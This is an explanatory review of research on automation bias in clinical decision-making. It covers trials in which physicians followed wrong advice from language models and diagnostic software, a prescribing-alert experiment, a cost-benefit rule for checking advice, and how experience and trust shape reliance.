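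Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent on average, compared with 73.3 percent for those given flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled physicians, six more than the results cover.

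The effect on the three cases with altered advice was probably larger than 14 points. If the groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. About 70 percent in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

But the control group received correct advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. That loss may have been small. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, although the model alone scored 92 percent. If correct advice helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, the inserted errors caused most of the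 14-point difference, but this is a guess because the two trials used different physicians, cases and models.

Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites a trial that matches this one as a clear demonstration of automation bias. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but the trial can't show how many correct diagnoses the physicians abandoned, because they gave no answers before they could see the advice.

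A later preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), describes a similar trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians who had AI training. All the physicians could consult advice that contained serious errors in three of six cases, and half the physicians saw warnings about its reliability. The warnings raised scores by 7.6 points (1.4 to 13.9). The trial had no group with error-free advice or without advice, so it cannot be used to estimate how much harm the errors did.

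### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had a better comparison group. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A GPT-4o-based assistant listened to every consultation and proposed diagnoses, but in a randomly chosen set the doctor could not see them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its suggestion.

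The doctors' leading diagnosis matched the software's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40 percent) when it was hidden. Most of the matches with visible suggestions would therefore probably have occurred even if the doctors had not seen them. The difference of about 16 points was not statistically significant, and the adjusted odds ratio was 2.08, with an interval from 0.89 to 5.19. The study was too small to rule out either no effect or a very large one.

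Across all the consultations, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three in 74.6 percent of cases with the assistant, up from 62.3 percent without it, after adjustment. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so neither the benefit nor the harm is a good estimate for ordinary practice.

### Right answers lost to a model with citations

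The preprint *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a model's real mistakes, whereas researchers wrote the errors themselves in the studies with flawed recommendations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with citations to medical literature and could revise their own. The study was not randomised, because every physician followed this order.

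Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. The reported counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that physicians had initially answered 48 of those correctly. They switched to a wrong answer in 17 of those 48.

| Right answers lost, as a share of | Goddard | Chanda and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
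| All decisions | 27 of 520 (5.2%) | 23 of 736 (3.1%) |
| Decisions with wrong advice | 27 of 156 (17.3%) | 17 of 92 (18.5%) |
| Decisions with wrong advice where the doctor began correct | about 27 of 78 (35%), if half began correct | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Wrong advice from the model misled physicians about as often as wrong advice from Goddard's simulator did. The model misled physicians in a smaller share of all decisions because it was wrong less often.

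When the physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 64 percent of cases, compared with roughly 37 percent for Goddard's doctors. The same break-even calculation gives a threshold of about 52 percent, well below the physicians' own accuracy of 71 percent. They also had fewer correct answers to give up when the model was wrong, because it tended to fail on questions that they found hard too.

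Chanda and colleagues argue that this was not automation bias, which they think would reduce resistance to wrong advice almost to zero. That standard is too strict, because people can over-rely on advice without following every wrong answer. A doctor who abandons a correct answer in a third of the cases where a model contradicts it has a serious problem.

The citations seem to have had a large effect. Physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one citation supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 when they judged that none did. However, the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and physicians who already found the answer persuasive may have been more willing to judge that its citations supported it.

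### Lost answers without wrong advice

Clinicians in that study changed six of the 23 right answers even though the model had agreed with those answers, so wrong advice did not cause these changes.

Clinicians sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one without following wrong advice, and these changes can outnumber those that do follow it. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), a study of image-recognition software, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones in 1,300 assessments. But in 33 of those 46, the software had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis. Only the other 13 could be cases of following wrong advice, so counting all 46 would overstate automation bias more than threefold. Goddard's experiment had no control group, so its 27 changes from right to wrong may also include a few that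 didn't follow wrong advice.

At the other extreme, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) reports that, across 1,680 pairs of diagnoses, physicians corrected 435 wrong diagnoses with a model's help and kept all 808 that were right. This is evidence that advice can help without obvious harm. It is weaker evidence that physicians resist wrong advice, because that depends on how often the model contradicted those 808 diagnoses. It is also surprising that physicians changed none of the 808, since clinicians in other studies changed right answers even when the software agreed with them.

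*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but that biased suggestions made the improvement much smaller.

### Reviews since 2012

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies from January 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies came from healthcare, and the others included work on finance, national security and hiring. The review updates the evidence on what influences automation bias but gives no new pooled rate to compare with the 26 percent from 2012.

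Its account of how researchers measure the bias helps to explain why. Most of the studies counted agreement with wrong recommendations. Others counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI, or used the "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves towards the advice. If a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 20 percent, the software says 60 percent and the doctor settles on 50 percent, the weight is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75. The weight is the same whether the software was right or wrong, so a high weight shows that the advice influenced the doctor, but not necessarily that the doctor made an error.

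Some studies in the review did not find automation bias. In one that Romeo and Conti describe, participants followed an algorithm's advice about teachers' contracts more readily when it agreed with ethnic stereotypes. In two others, participants also showed no general deference to AI, and the researchers attributed their choices mainly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what people already believe.

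A narrower review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), looked at 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. It concludes that the results are difficult to compare because researchers still lack common measures. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they would provide little evidence about doctors even with a common measure.

According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a newer pooled analysis of language-model assistance by Wang and colleagues found that clinicians with a model outperformed clinicians without one on several diagnostic measures, but that the effects varied and there was a substantial risk of publication bias. The analysis averages results over right and wrong advice, so it does not replace the 2012 estimate.

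### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The family doctors in Spain matched 57 percent of the wrong suggestions they saw, but they also matched 40 percent of the wrong suggestions that were hidden from them. The difference of about 16 points is close to the 18 percent in the dermatology study and to Goddard's result, where doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after 17 percent of wrong advice.

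In three small studies, wrong advice made about one decision in six wrong, but their close agreement may be luck. The 2012 review's pooled studies gave a difference of 12 points, and in a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, radiologists' accuracy was 37 to 60 points lower with wrong suggestions, depending on their experience.

The choice of comparison group can change the size of an effect even if doctors behave identically. Romeo and Conti report an ECG experiment by Bond and colleagues in which wrong computer diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85 to 42 percent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 percent among other physicians. They don't say whether the higher figures come from ECGs with correct computer diagnoses or with none. The other physicians' higher figure slightly exceeds the cardiology fellows', which suggests that correct diagnoses had helped them. If so, these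 drops, like the 14-point drop in Pakistan, are partly due to the loss of correct advice.

The format of a model's output also affects how often clinicians follow wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a radiology study, adherence to wrong diagnoses ranged from 25 to 80 percent across formats. That range is wider than most of the differences between studies, so a single rate for language models would hide this variation.

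Experiments also expose doctors to far more mistakes than a useful product would make. In the Pakistani trial, one group received flawed advice on half of its cases, and in Goddard's experiment 30 percent of cases had flawed advice. Doctors who keep encountering errors may become suspicious, so these experiments might understate how often doctors would follow a rare error from a system they had used happily for months. They could also overstate it if researchers choose unusually convincing errors.

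Finally, any error rate depends on experts agreeing on the right answer. Three experts who checked a sample of Goddard's marking agreed 85 percent of the time, even though prescribing is a fairly orderly task. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, physicians between them chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case. When specialists disagree this much, the number who "followed wrong advice" would depend heavily on who marked the answers.

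## How wrong advice becomes a wrong decision

Suppose a junior doctor admits a patient to hospital and enters the patient's regular medicines in an electronic prescribing system. The patient has kidney disease, which makes one of the medicines dangerous, but the software does not flag that medicine and instead flags a safe one. The doctor can make an omission error by prescribing the dangerous medicine and a commission error by leaving out the safe one.

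### From the alert to the prescription

The alert appears as soon as the doctor enters the safe medicine, often before the doctor has formed an opinion of it. The doctor then has no independent answer to compare with the software's.

The alert also draws attention to one medicine at the expense of the others. The dangerous medicine looks like every other line on the list, and the doctor may also be distracted by a ringing phone. False alerts take up time even when nobody believes them. Alberdi and colleagues note that radiologists try to work out why breast screening software has marked each spot, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. If a correct mark sits among many obviously false ones, the radiologist may dismiss the whole cluster and miss the cancer. Over-reliance can't explain that error, because the radiologist distrusted software that was right.

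Next, the doctor may look for other evidence. A drug reference would reveal both of the software's mistakes, but the doctor may not open one, may stop reading too early, or may look up only the medicine with the alert.

A doctor who finds evidence against an alert has to weigh one against the other. How much the alert should count depends on how often the software is right and how sure the doctor is. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* examines this step in a simpler task, in which participants judged a direction of motion with advice from an agent, and both stated their confidence. As the title indicates, participants combined the advice with their own judgment sensibly but imperfectly.

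Alberdi and colleagues describe two ways in which readers in breast screening can give the software's advice the wrong weight. The software they studied was meant only to point out areas that a reader might overlook, and under its instructions, readers were not to cancel a recall (a decision to call a woman back for tests) because a mark was missing. A reader who cancels one for that reason gives the missing mark a meaning that the designers never intended. The second error is harder to notice, because a reader may unknowingly start to demand stronger signs of cancer before recalling a woman without a mark.

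Finally, the doctor keeps or changes the prescription. The software's design can influence this choice. In the prescribing experiment below, a student could follow an alert by removing the medicine but had to give a reason to override it.

### How alerts changed what students checked

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree a simulated prescribing system and a series of fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The students had to prescribe everything except medicines they believed to be errors.

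Every student worked under three conditions. In one, the software was off. In another, it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. In the third, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. Throughout, students could consult a standard drug reference, which contained enough information to identify the errors. The researchers told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and that they should always double-check and believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

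The system recorded which reference pages each student opened and for how long. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analysed these records for six of each student's scenarios. They left out three others in which the experiment interrupted students while they were checking. This left 240 scenarios in each condition, half with three medicines and half with eight.

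| | Software off | Correct alert | Wrong alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student opened the reference for the dangerous medicine | 113 (47.1%) | 106 (44.2%) | 37 (15.4%) |
| Missed the danger after opening it | 35.4% | 7.5% | 45.9% |
| Missed the danger without opening it | 57.5% | 9.0% | 82.8% |
| Missed the danger, all scenarios | 47.1% | 8.3% | 77.1% |

Correct alerts cut the share of dangers that students missed from 47 percent without software to 8 percent. When the software flagged the wrong medicine, students missed 77 percent and looked up the dangerous medicine only a third as often as they did without software.

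The students still did some checking. About half the time, they looked up whichever medicine had an alert, whether the alert was right or wrong, but they rarely looked up a dangerous medicine without one. The false alert appeared in 227 of the 240 scenarios, and students opened the reference for the wrongly flagged medicine in 111 of those (49 percent). In scenarios where they opened any reference, they spent an estimated 34 percent of their time reading references with the software off, but only 27 percent with wrong alerts and 18 percent with correct ones.

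After a false alert, students left out the safe medicine in 46 percent of cases if they had opened its reference page and in 83 percent if they hadn't. (These match the percentages for missed dangers by coincidence, as the underlying counts differ.)

Reduced checking probably accounts for less than half of the additional missed dangers. If students with wrong alerts had opened the right page as often as unaided students, but still made errors at the rates in the table, they would have missed about 65 percent of dangers instead of 77. That difference is 12 of the 30 percentage points that wrong alerts added. The same calculation with the unaided students' error rates gives only 7 points. The rest of the increase arose because students did worse with wrong alerts whether or not they opened the page.

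This calculation assumes that opening a page caused the lower error rate. Lyell and colleagues consider a causal link very likely, and reading about a danger almost certainly helps people notice it. But the researchers did not assign students to check or not. A student who already suspected a medicine had more reason to look it up, and careful students may both check more and know more. Either pattern would make checking look more effective than it is.

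### Shortcuts, responsibility and attention

The oldest explanation is that people use advice as a shortcut. This idea is already in Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias, and Lyell and colleagues connect it to the "cognitive miser", people's preference for quick, adequate thinking over slow, accurate thinking. Records from their experiment fit this explanation. In a separate analysis of the same experiment, students who missed dangers also had a lower cognitive load (the mental effort a task takes) than students who caught them, which suggests that they were putting in too little effort rather than being overloaded. But there was no such difference for commission errors. Unaided students also skipped the relevant page more than half the time, so software can't be the only cause of shortcuts.

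Another explanation is that people hand responsibility to the system. Alberdi and colleagues compare this with social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group because others share the responsibility. In their account, users weigh their trust in the software against confidence in their own ability, and defer to the software when it seems better at the task. But they think the mere presence of a second "reader" may be enough even without trust, especially in difficult cases with no better source of information. The prescribing experiment can't test this explanation, because students would leave the reference closed whether they felt less responsible or wanted to save effort. To separate these two causes, researchers would have to vary who is responsible for the result while keeping the effort of checking the same.

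Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention, which implies that automation bias is not only an error of judgement. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, says that both problems depend on the person, the situation and the system, and that both occur in novices and experts. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. The behaviour of the students in Australia is consistent with the second conclusion, because they were clearly told to double-check but mostly did not check the medicine that mattered.

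People can look at evidence that contradicts the software and still miss it, a failure of attention that researchers call "looking but not seeing". Manzey and colleagues, whose work Lyell and colleagues describe, suggest that people who rely on automation put less mental effort into what they are looking at. A doctor might skim the reference page without connecting the warning about kidneys with the patient's history.

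The prescribing experiment offers only weak evidence that software causes people to miss a danger after opening the right reference page. Students who had opened the right page missed the danger in 17 of 37 scenarios (46 percent) with wrong alerts and in 40 of 113 (35 percent) with the software off. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many students evidently had trouble using the reference even without the software.

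The attention theory explains well why checking followed the alerts. It needs to be applied carefully, though, because the students still made many errors with no time limit and no second task. Lyell and colleagues report that the prevailing view in human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) was that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks. Their result counts against that view and suggests that an alert can misdirect attention within a single task.

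These explanations are compatible. A student can look only at the flagged medicine because the alert attracts attention, then skip the others because checking is tedious. But the remedy depends on the cause. A reference that is easier to use would help someone who is saving effort, but might do little for someone who believes the software is now responsible for safety.

### When a check is worth its cost

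Nobody can check everything, and Lyell and colleagues call verifying every prescription impractical and undesirable. Some deference to the advice must therefore be reasonable, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much.

Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the fault if there is one, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. Someone who follows the advice without checking has an expected loss of *qL*. Someone who checks pays *c* and still suffers the loss when the check fails to find the fault, for a total of *c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is better when

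*c* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L* < *qL*

which simplifies to

*qdL* > *c*

Checking advice is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time and effort of checking. That expected loss is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that the check finds the error, times the loss avoided by finding it.

Suppose a program that recommends doses is wrong once in 200 prescriptions. Looking up the dose takes a doctor two minutes and catches 60 percent of the errors. If preventing one wrong dose is worth 500 minutes of the doctor's time, each check is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × 500 = 1.5 minutes on average. That is less than the two minutes it takes, so the doctor should skip the check.

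This doctor writes 1,000 prescriptions without checking any, and so prescribes all five wrong doses. Each is a commission error by Skitka's definition, because the doctor followed wrong advice without consulting available evidence. Yet checking every dose would have taken 2,000 minutes and prevented only three of the errors, worth 1,500 minutes in total.

If the program is wrong once in 50 prescriptions, a check is worth 6 minutes and the doctor should look up every dose. The checks find 12 of the 20 wrong doses, and the doctor prescribes the other eight. That is more commission errors than the other doctor made without checking any doses, so a count of errors is a poor measure of whether someone checks enough.

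The stakes matter as much as the software's accuracy. If a wrong dose of a drug could kill, the loss might be equivalent to 50,000 minutes. Checking that dose would be worth 150 minutes even with the better program, so a sensible doctor would always check it, even while skipping most other checks.

The rule leaves out two things that pull in opposite directions. Checks can spoil good advice, as when a doctor misreads the reference and changes a correct dose. If *f* is the chance of this happening and *M* is the resulting loss, the condition becomes

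*qdL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*fM*

When advice is usually right, checking it can do more harm than good, even if the check rarely spoils correct advice. With the less accurate program, suppose a check has a 1 percent chance of spoiling a correct dose, again at a loss of 500 minutes. That risk adds an average of 4.9 minutes to the two minutes the check takes, and the total of 6.9 minutes exceeds the 6 minutes the check is worth.

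But a check also shows how reliable the software is. A doctor who never opens the reference can't discover that the program has become worse since its last update, and will go on using an outdated value of *q*. So occasional checks can be worthwhile even when the simple rule wouldn't justify them.

An easy check may also be the wrong check. When a programmer reruns tests that already pass despite a silent defect, *d* is zero for that defect, so the check has no value however serious the defect is.

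### Reasonable reliance and hindsight

After an error, everyone knows that the advice was wrong and that the doctor could have opened the reference with one click, but when deciding, the doctor knew only that the advice was usually right. An investigator who judges the decision as if *q* had been 1 will find carelessness in almost every case, including the five wrong doses that the doctor was right not to look for.

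Alberdi and colleagues make a version of this argument about omission errors. They use "normative reliance" to mean reliance that fits a rational way of making decisions. In one of the two forms they describe, users learn from experience that unmarked areas rarely contain anything, so they search those areas less. This is especially reasonable when they lack the time to search everything closely.

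The other form comes from a limit on how many alarms an organisation can handle. A breast screening programme, for example, can recall only so many women. Software that marks more suspicious areas leads to more recalls, so readers compensate by recalling fewer women for borderline signs that the software didn't mark. Suppose a reader working alone finds 7 of 10 cancers, and with the software finds 6 of those 7 plus 2 others. He now misses a cancer he would have caught alone, which looks like automation bias, but he misses 2 cancers in total instead of 3.

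That gain is an average, and it does not help a woman whose cancer the reader missed. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a tool can reduce the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. A way of reading scans that is rational on average can therefore be unfair, and the extra misses may be the more serious ones.

They object to treating complacency as the default explanation, though they do not deny that it exists. Their reason is that a designer who assumes complacency will turn to training and warnings when the cause may be false marks, time pressure or a stricter threshold. Even a sensible remedy could fail if it doesn't address the actual cause. Requiring readers to record a decision before they see the marks might make them search more thoroughly, but it would also take time and might not affect how strictly they judge unmarked areas.

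### Evidence of too little checking

Answering this argument requires showing that people check less than they should, and an error alone does not show that. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, most definitions of complacency include both monitoring a system less often than is justified and the failures that follow. Yet researchers have often measured complacency as a missed or slowly detected failure, without estimating how often the operator should have checked.

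The same paper describes a study in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, which seems sensible because the rule recommends more checking as *q* rises. But even with an unreliable system, they detected fewer failures than people working manually. This suggests that they monitored too little but doesn't prove it, because someone with partly useful help may reasonably monitor less than someone with none.

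The prescribing experiment allows a rough test against the rule. In the scenarios with three medicines and the software on, one in four of the medicines without an alert was dangerous. Students who opened the page for the dangerous one were 32 percentage points less likely to miss the danger. If checking caused that difference, looking up an unflagged medicine reduced the expected loss by 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08 of the loss from a missed danger. If a check takes one minute, it was justified for any loss above about 12 minutes of a doctor's time. One minute is probably an overestimate, because the median time for a whole three-medicine scenario was under three minutes.

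The students could not have known how poor the software was, because the researchers had called it highly accurate. But even if a student had believed that only one unflagged medicine in 40 was dangerous, checking would have been justified if missing a dangerous one meant a loss of more than about two hours. A clinical pharmacist rated the dangers in the nine scenarios as potentially lethal in one, serious in five and significant in three, so the students checked too little for real patients.

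The patients were fictional, though, and the students faced no consequences for missing a danger, so they may have been rational to save their own time. The same conflict exists in a hospital, where the doctor spends time on the check but the patient bears most of the loss if a danger is missed. A doctor can therefore do all the checking that is worthwhile for them and still do too little for the patient. Students without the software also often failed to look up the dangerous medicine, so the software worsened an existing shortfall.

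More convincing evidence comes from cases where checking takes almost no effort. The students in Skitka's study had gauges in front of them that they knew to be accurate, but still followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. They were also steering, so glancing at a gauge took some attention away from that task, but probably too little to justify so many errors.

People sometimes follow wrong advice even after checking it, when saving time can no longer be the reason. In the prescribing experiment, students opened the reference page that contradicted a false alert in 111 scenarios and still left out the safe medicine in 51 of them. Across the full set of scenarios, unaided students wrongly left out the corresponding medicine only 7 percent of the time. In some of the 51 scenarios, students may have understood the page and left the medicine out to be safe, which would be defensible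 if prescribing a dangerous medicine seemed much worse than omitting a necessary one. But they had been told to believe the reference over the alert.

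## Experience, confidence and trust

The students who followed false alerts that contradicted the drug reference had not yet qualified as doctors. Experienced doctors might have done better, because they would more often have had their own answer to compare with the alert. Most of the evidence in the 2012 review supports this. But good advice also helps people most when they know the task less well, and they may monitor a system less once they are familiar with it.

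Experience with the task and experience with the system are separate factors. A cardiologist in the first week of using new ECG software may have read thousands of tracings but has never seen this software make a mistake. A junior doctor who has used it since medical school may know its usual mistakes but lack the skill to spot an unusual one.

### Experience of the task

Experience affected over-reliance in eight of the review's 74 papers. According to Goddard, automation bias was more common among people with little experience of the task, while more experienced physicians relied less on the software and were more likely to recognise wrong advice. In one study of software that marks medical images, less experienced readers improved most overall, but more experienced readers also showed automation bias.

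The same willingness to take advice can help a beginner and harm a specialist. Suppose a program answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A beginner would get 50 right alone and a specialist 85, and their mistakes are unrelated to the program's. Both switch to the program's answer half the time when they disagree with it.

| Questions out of 100 | Beginner | Specialist |
| --- | --- | --- |
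| Right alone | 50 | 85 |
| Wrong alone, program right | 40 | 12 |
| Right alone, program wrong | 10 | 17 |
| Right after seeing the advice | 65 | 82.5 |

The beginner corrects 20 wrong answers and changes 5 right ones to wrong, while the specialist corrects 6 and changes 8.5 to wrong. A researcher who counted only the right answers changed to wrong would conclude that the specialist was more biased, although both were equally ready to switch.

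### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. They read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control when it was wrong.

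The first ten mammograms were a training set, and all ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 had a wrong suggestion.

| Radiologists | Correct grades with right suggestions | Correct grades with wrong suggestions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

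The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, but with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists graded an average of about 2.4 of the 12 mammograms correctly, compared with about 5.5 for very experienced radiologists. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, still got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

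Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a real screening programme, such mistakes could send healthy women for further tests.

The experiment clearly shows that the suggestions influenced all three groups, but it shows much less clearly how far experience protected them from harm. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so the differences in the table combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

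Suppose that, without suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would have graded 50 percent of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 75 percent. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 30 points. The inexperienced group's larger drop in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions would be entirely due to right suggestions helping it more, by about 30 points compared with 7. Experience would then offer no protection against wrong suggestions, a possibility that can't be ruled out from the accuracy figures alone.

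The size of the drop may not apply to ordinary practice either. The radiologists had reason to trust the system after ten correct suggestions in a row, but it was then wrong 30 percent of the time. Sánchez classifies evidence from simulated reading experiments as a signal that needs further testing.

### Readers with and without AI

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared readings with and without AI, which the mammography experiment did not do. Nine readers each examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels both ways and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Some of the AI's marks were false, including one on a harmless widening where a small artery branches off.

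Without AI, inexperienced readers gave the scans with false marks the lowest rating, "unremarkable", in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in 7 of 30. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

This is better evidence that experience protects people from false alarms, because the same readers also rated the same scans without the marks. But each group made only 30 readings in each condition, and these came from a few people, so the study could have failed to detect that the very experienced readers were somewhat susceptible. The result also concerns false marks, so it doesn't show whether these readers would have noticed an aneurysm that the AI had missed.

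### Experience of the system

Familiarity with a system can make people less careful. Goddard describes a 2005 study by Bailey in which people with more experience of a particular system monitored it less well. Goddard attributes this to habituation, the tendency to stop responding to something familiar. Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation*, describes a related finding by Riley from 1996 that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

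Goddard also suggests that experience with a system could reduce over-reliance, because people may learn how often it fails, and a memorable mistake may teach them to check its advice. So what happened while someone used a program probably matters more than how long they used it. Seeing only correct advice teaches a doctor to expect more of it, whereas seeing the program mishandle kidney disease teaches them when to check it.

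Even a long run of correct advice is weak evidence that a program is safe. If a program is wrong 1.5 percent of the time, it still has about a 5 percent chance of giving 200 correct answers in a row. A doctor who saw such a run and stopped checking would receive, on average, about 15 wrong answers in the next 1,000.

### Self-confidence and trust

When a doctor disagrees with a program, the doctor has to decide which of them is more likely to be right. The engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray described reliance on automation as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in one's own ability. On this account, two doctors who trust a program equally can use it very differently if one is less sure of their own judgement.

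Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), supervised by Moray, tested the idea in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust and self-confidence as they worked. Faults affected trust over several trials.

Lee then used a statistical model to follow the ratings over time. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards manual or automatic control together accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three controllers. In a further experiment with different faults, the results were similar, and the operators' biases corresponded to their general attitudes to automation.

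That is a close fit, but the model predicts how much people use automation, not whether they use it well. The operators could also switch the controllers off. A doctor who reads an ECG with a diagnosis printed at the top has no such choice, and may be influenced by the printout without deciding to rely on it.

The studies in the 2012 review generally agree with Lee and Moray. In three multitasking experiments, people who were more confident in their own decisions relied less on automated help. In Dreiseitl's 2005 study of software for diagnosing skin lesions, physicians were more likely to accept the software's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis.

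Deferring when unsure is often sensible. In the example of the beginner and the specialist, the beginner disagrees with the program on 50 questions, and the program is right on 40 of them. The specialist disagrees with it on 29, and the program is right on 12. The beginner would get the most questions right by always accepting the program's answer, even though this means following wrong advice on ten questions they had answered correctly. The specialist would do better to ignore the program unless there is reason to trust it on a particular question.

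Beginners may therefore make more errors from wrong advice even when they judge their own ability correctly and don't trust the system too much. People rely on advice too much or too little when their confidence in themselves or their trust in the system doesn't match actual performance. For example, a specialist who underrates their own skill will give up too many right answers, and an overconfident beginner will reject useful corrections.

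In a 2008 study by Walsham, detection software made one reader with less experience more confident but did not appear to improve that reader's performance. Confidence, or reluctance to change an answer, may also explain why the more experienced general practitioners in Goddard's experiment changed fewer answers.

Trust can come from a system's reputation as well as its performance. Goddard cites work by Madhavan in which people relied more on automation presented as an expert system than on automation presented as a novice. In a 2003 study, Dzindolet and colleagues found a "positivity bias", a tendency to trust an automated aid more than a human one. A doctor may therefore trust a program before seeing any of its advice.

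### Individual differences

Some people are more inclined to trust than others, but the evidence that a questionnaire can identify those most at risk of automation bias is poor. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people took a questionnaire on their potential for complacency and then monitored an automated system. When the system's reliability was constant, people with high scores detected 53.4 percent of its failures and people with low scores detected 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect.

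Lee and See note that people who readily trust others are no more gullible than anyone else, and that in one study they were better at predicting who deserved trust. People who readily trust automation might similarly be better at adjusting their trust to its actual performance. But Goddard describes a 2005 study by Prinzel in which people with high complacency potential monitored automation less well. Because the results conflict, a hospital would have little reason to select staff by such a score.

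How people make decisions may also affect automation bias. Goddard distinguishes compensatory strategies, in which a person weighs all the evidence so that one finding can offset another, from non-compensatory ones, which use as little information as possible. A doctor using a non-compensatory strategy might diagnose from the ECG printout alone, while one who also weighed the symptoms and blood tests would have more chances to notice a mistake. Goddard lists several studies that link over-reliance to personality or thinking style, but few of these links come from clinical work.

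### When better systems make people less careful

People tend to trust systems that have worked well, so they can miss the rare failures of a very reliable system. Goddard reports that complacency errors increased in several studies when automation was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that people sometimes did better with less reliable automation because they stayed alert. Lee's thesis supports the second finding, since operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

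A system that makes people complacent can still be safer if it fails rarely enough. Suppose one program fails in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch 70 percent of the failures, leaving 3 uncaught. A more reliable program fails in 2 cases and its users catch 20 percent, leaving 1.6. If the second program failed in 5 cases and its users still caught 20 percent, 4 failures would go uncaught, more than with the first program.

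A less reliable system makes people vigilant again only if they can see its failures. A program that regularly flags absurd drug interactions quickly loses its users' trust. If it instead misses real interactions just as often, users may never find out and so keep trusting it.

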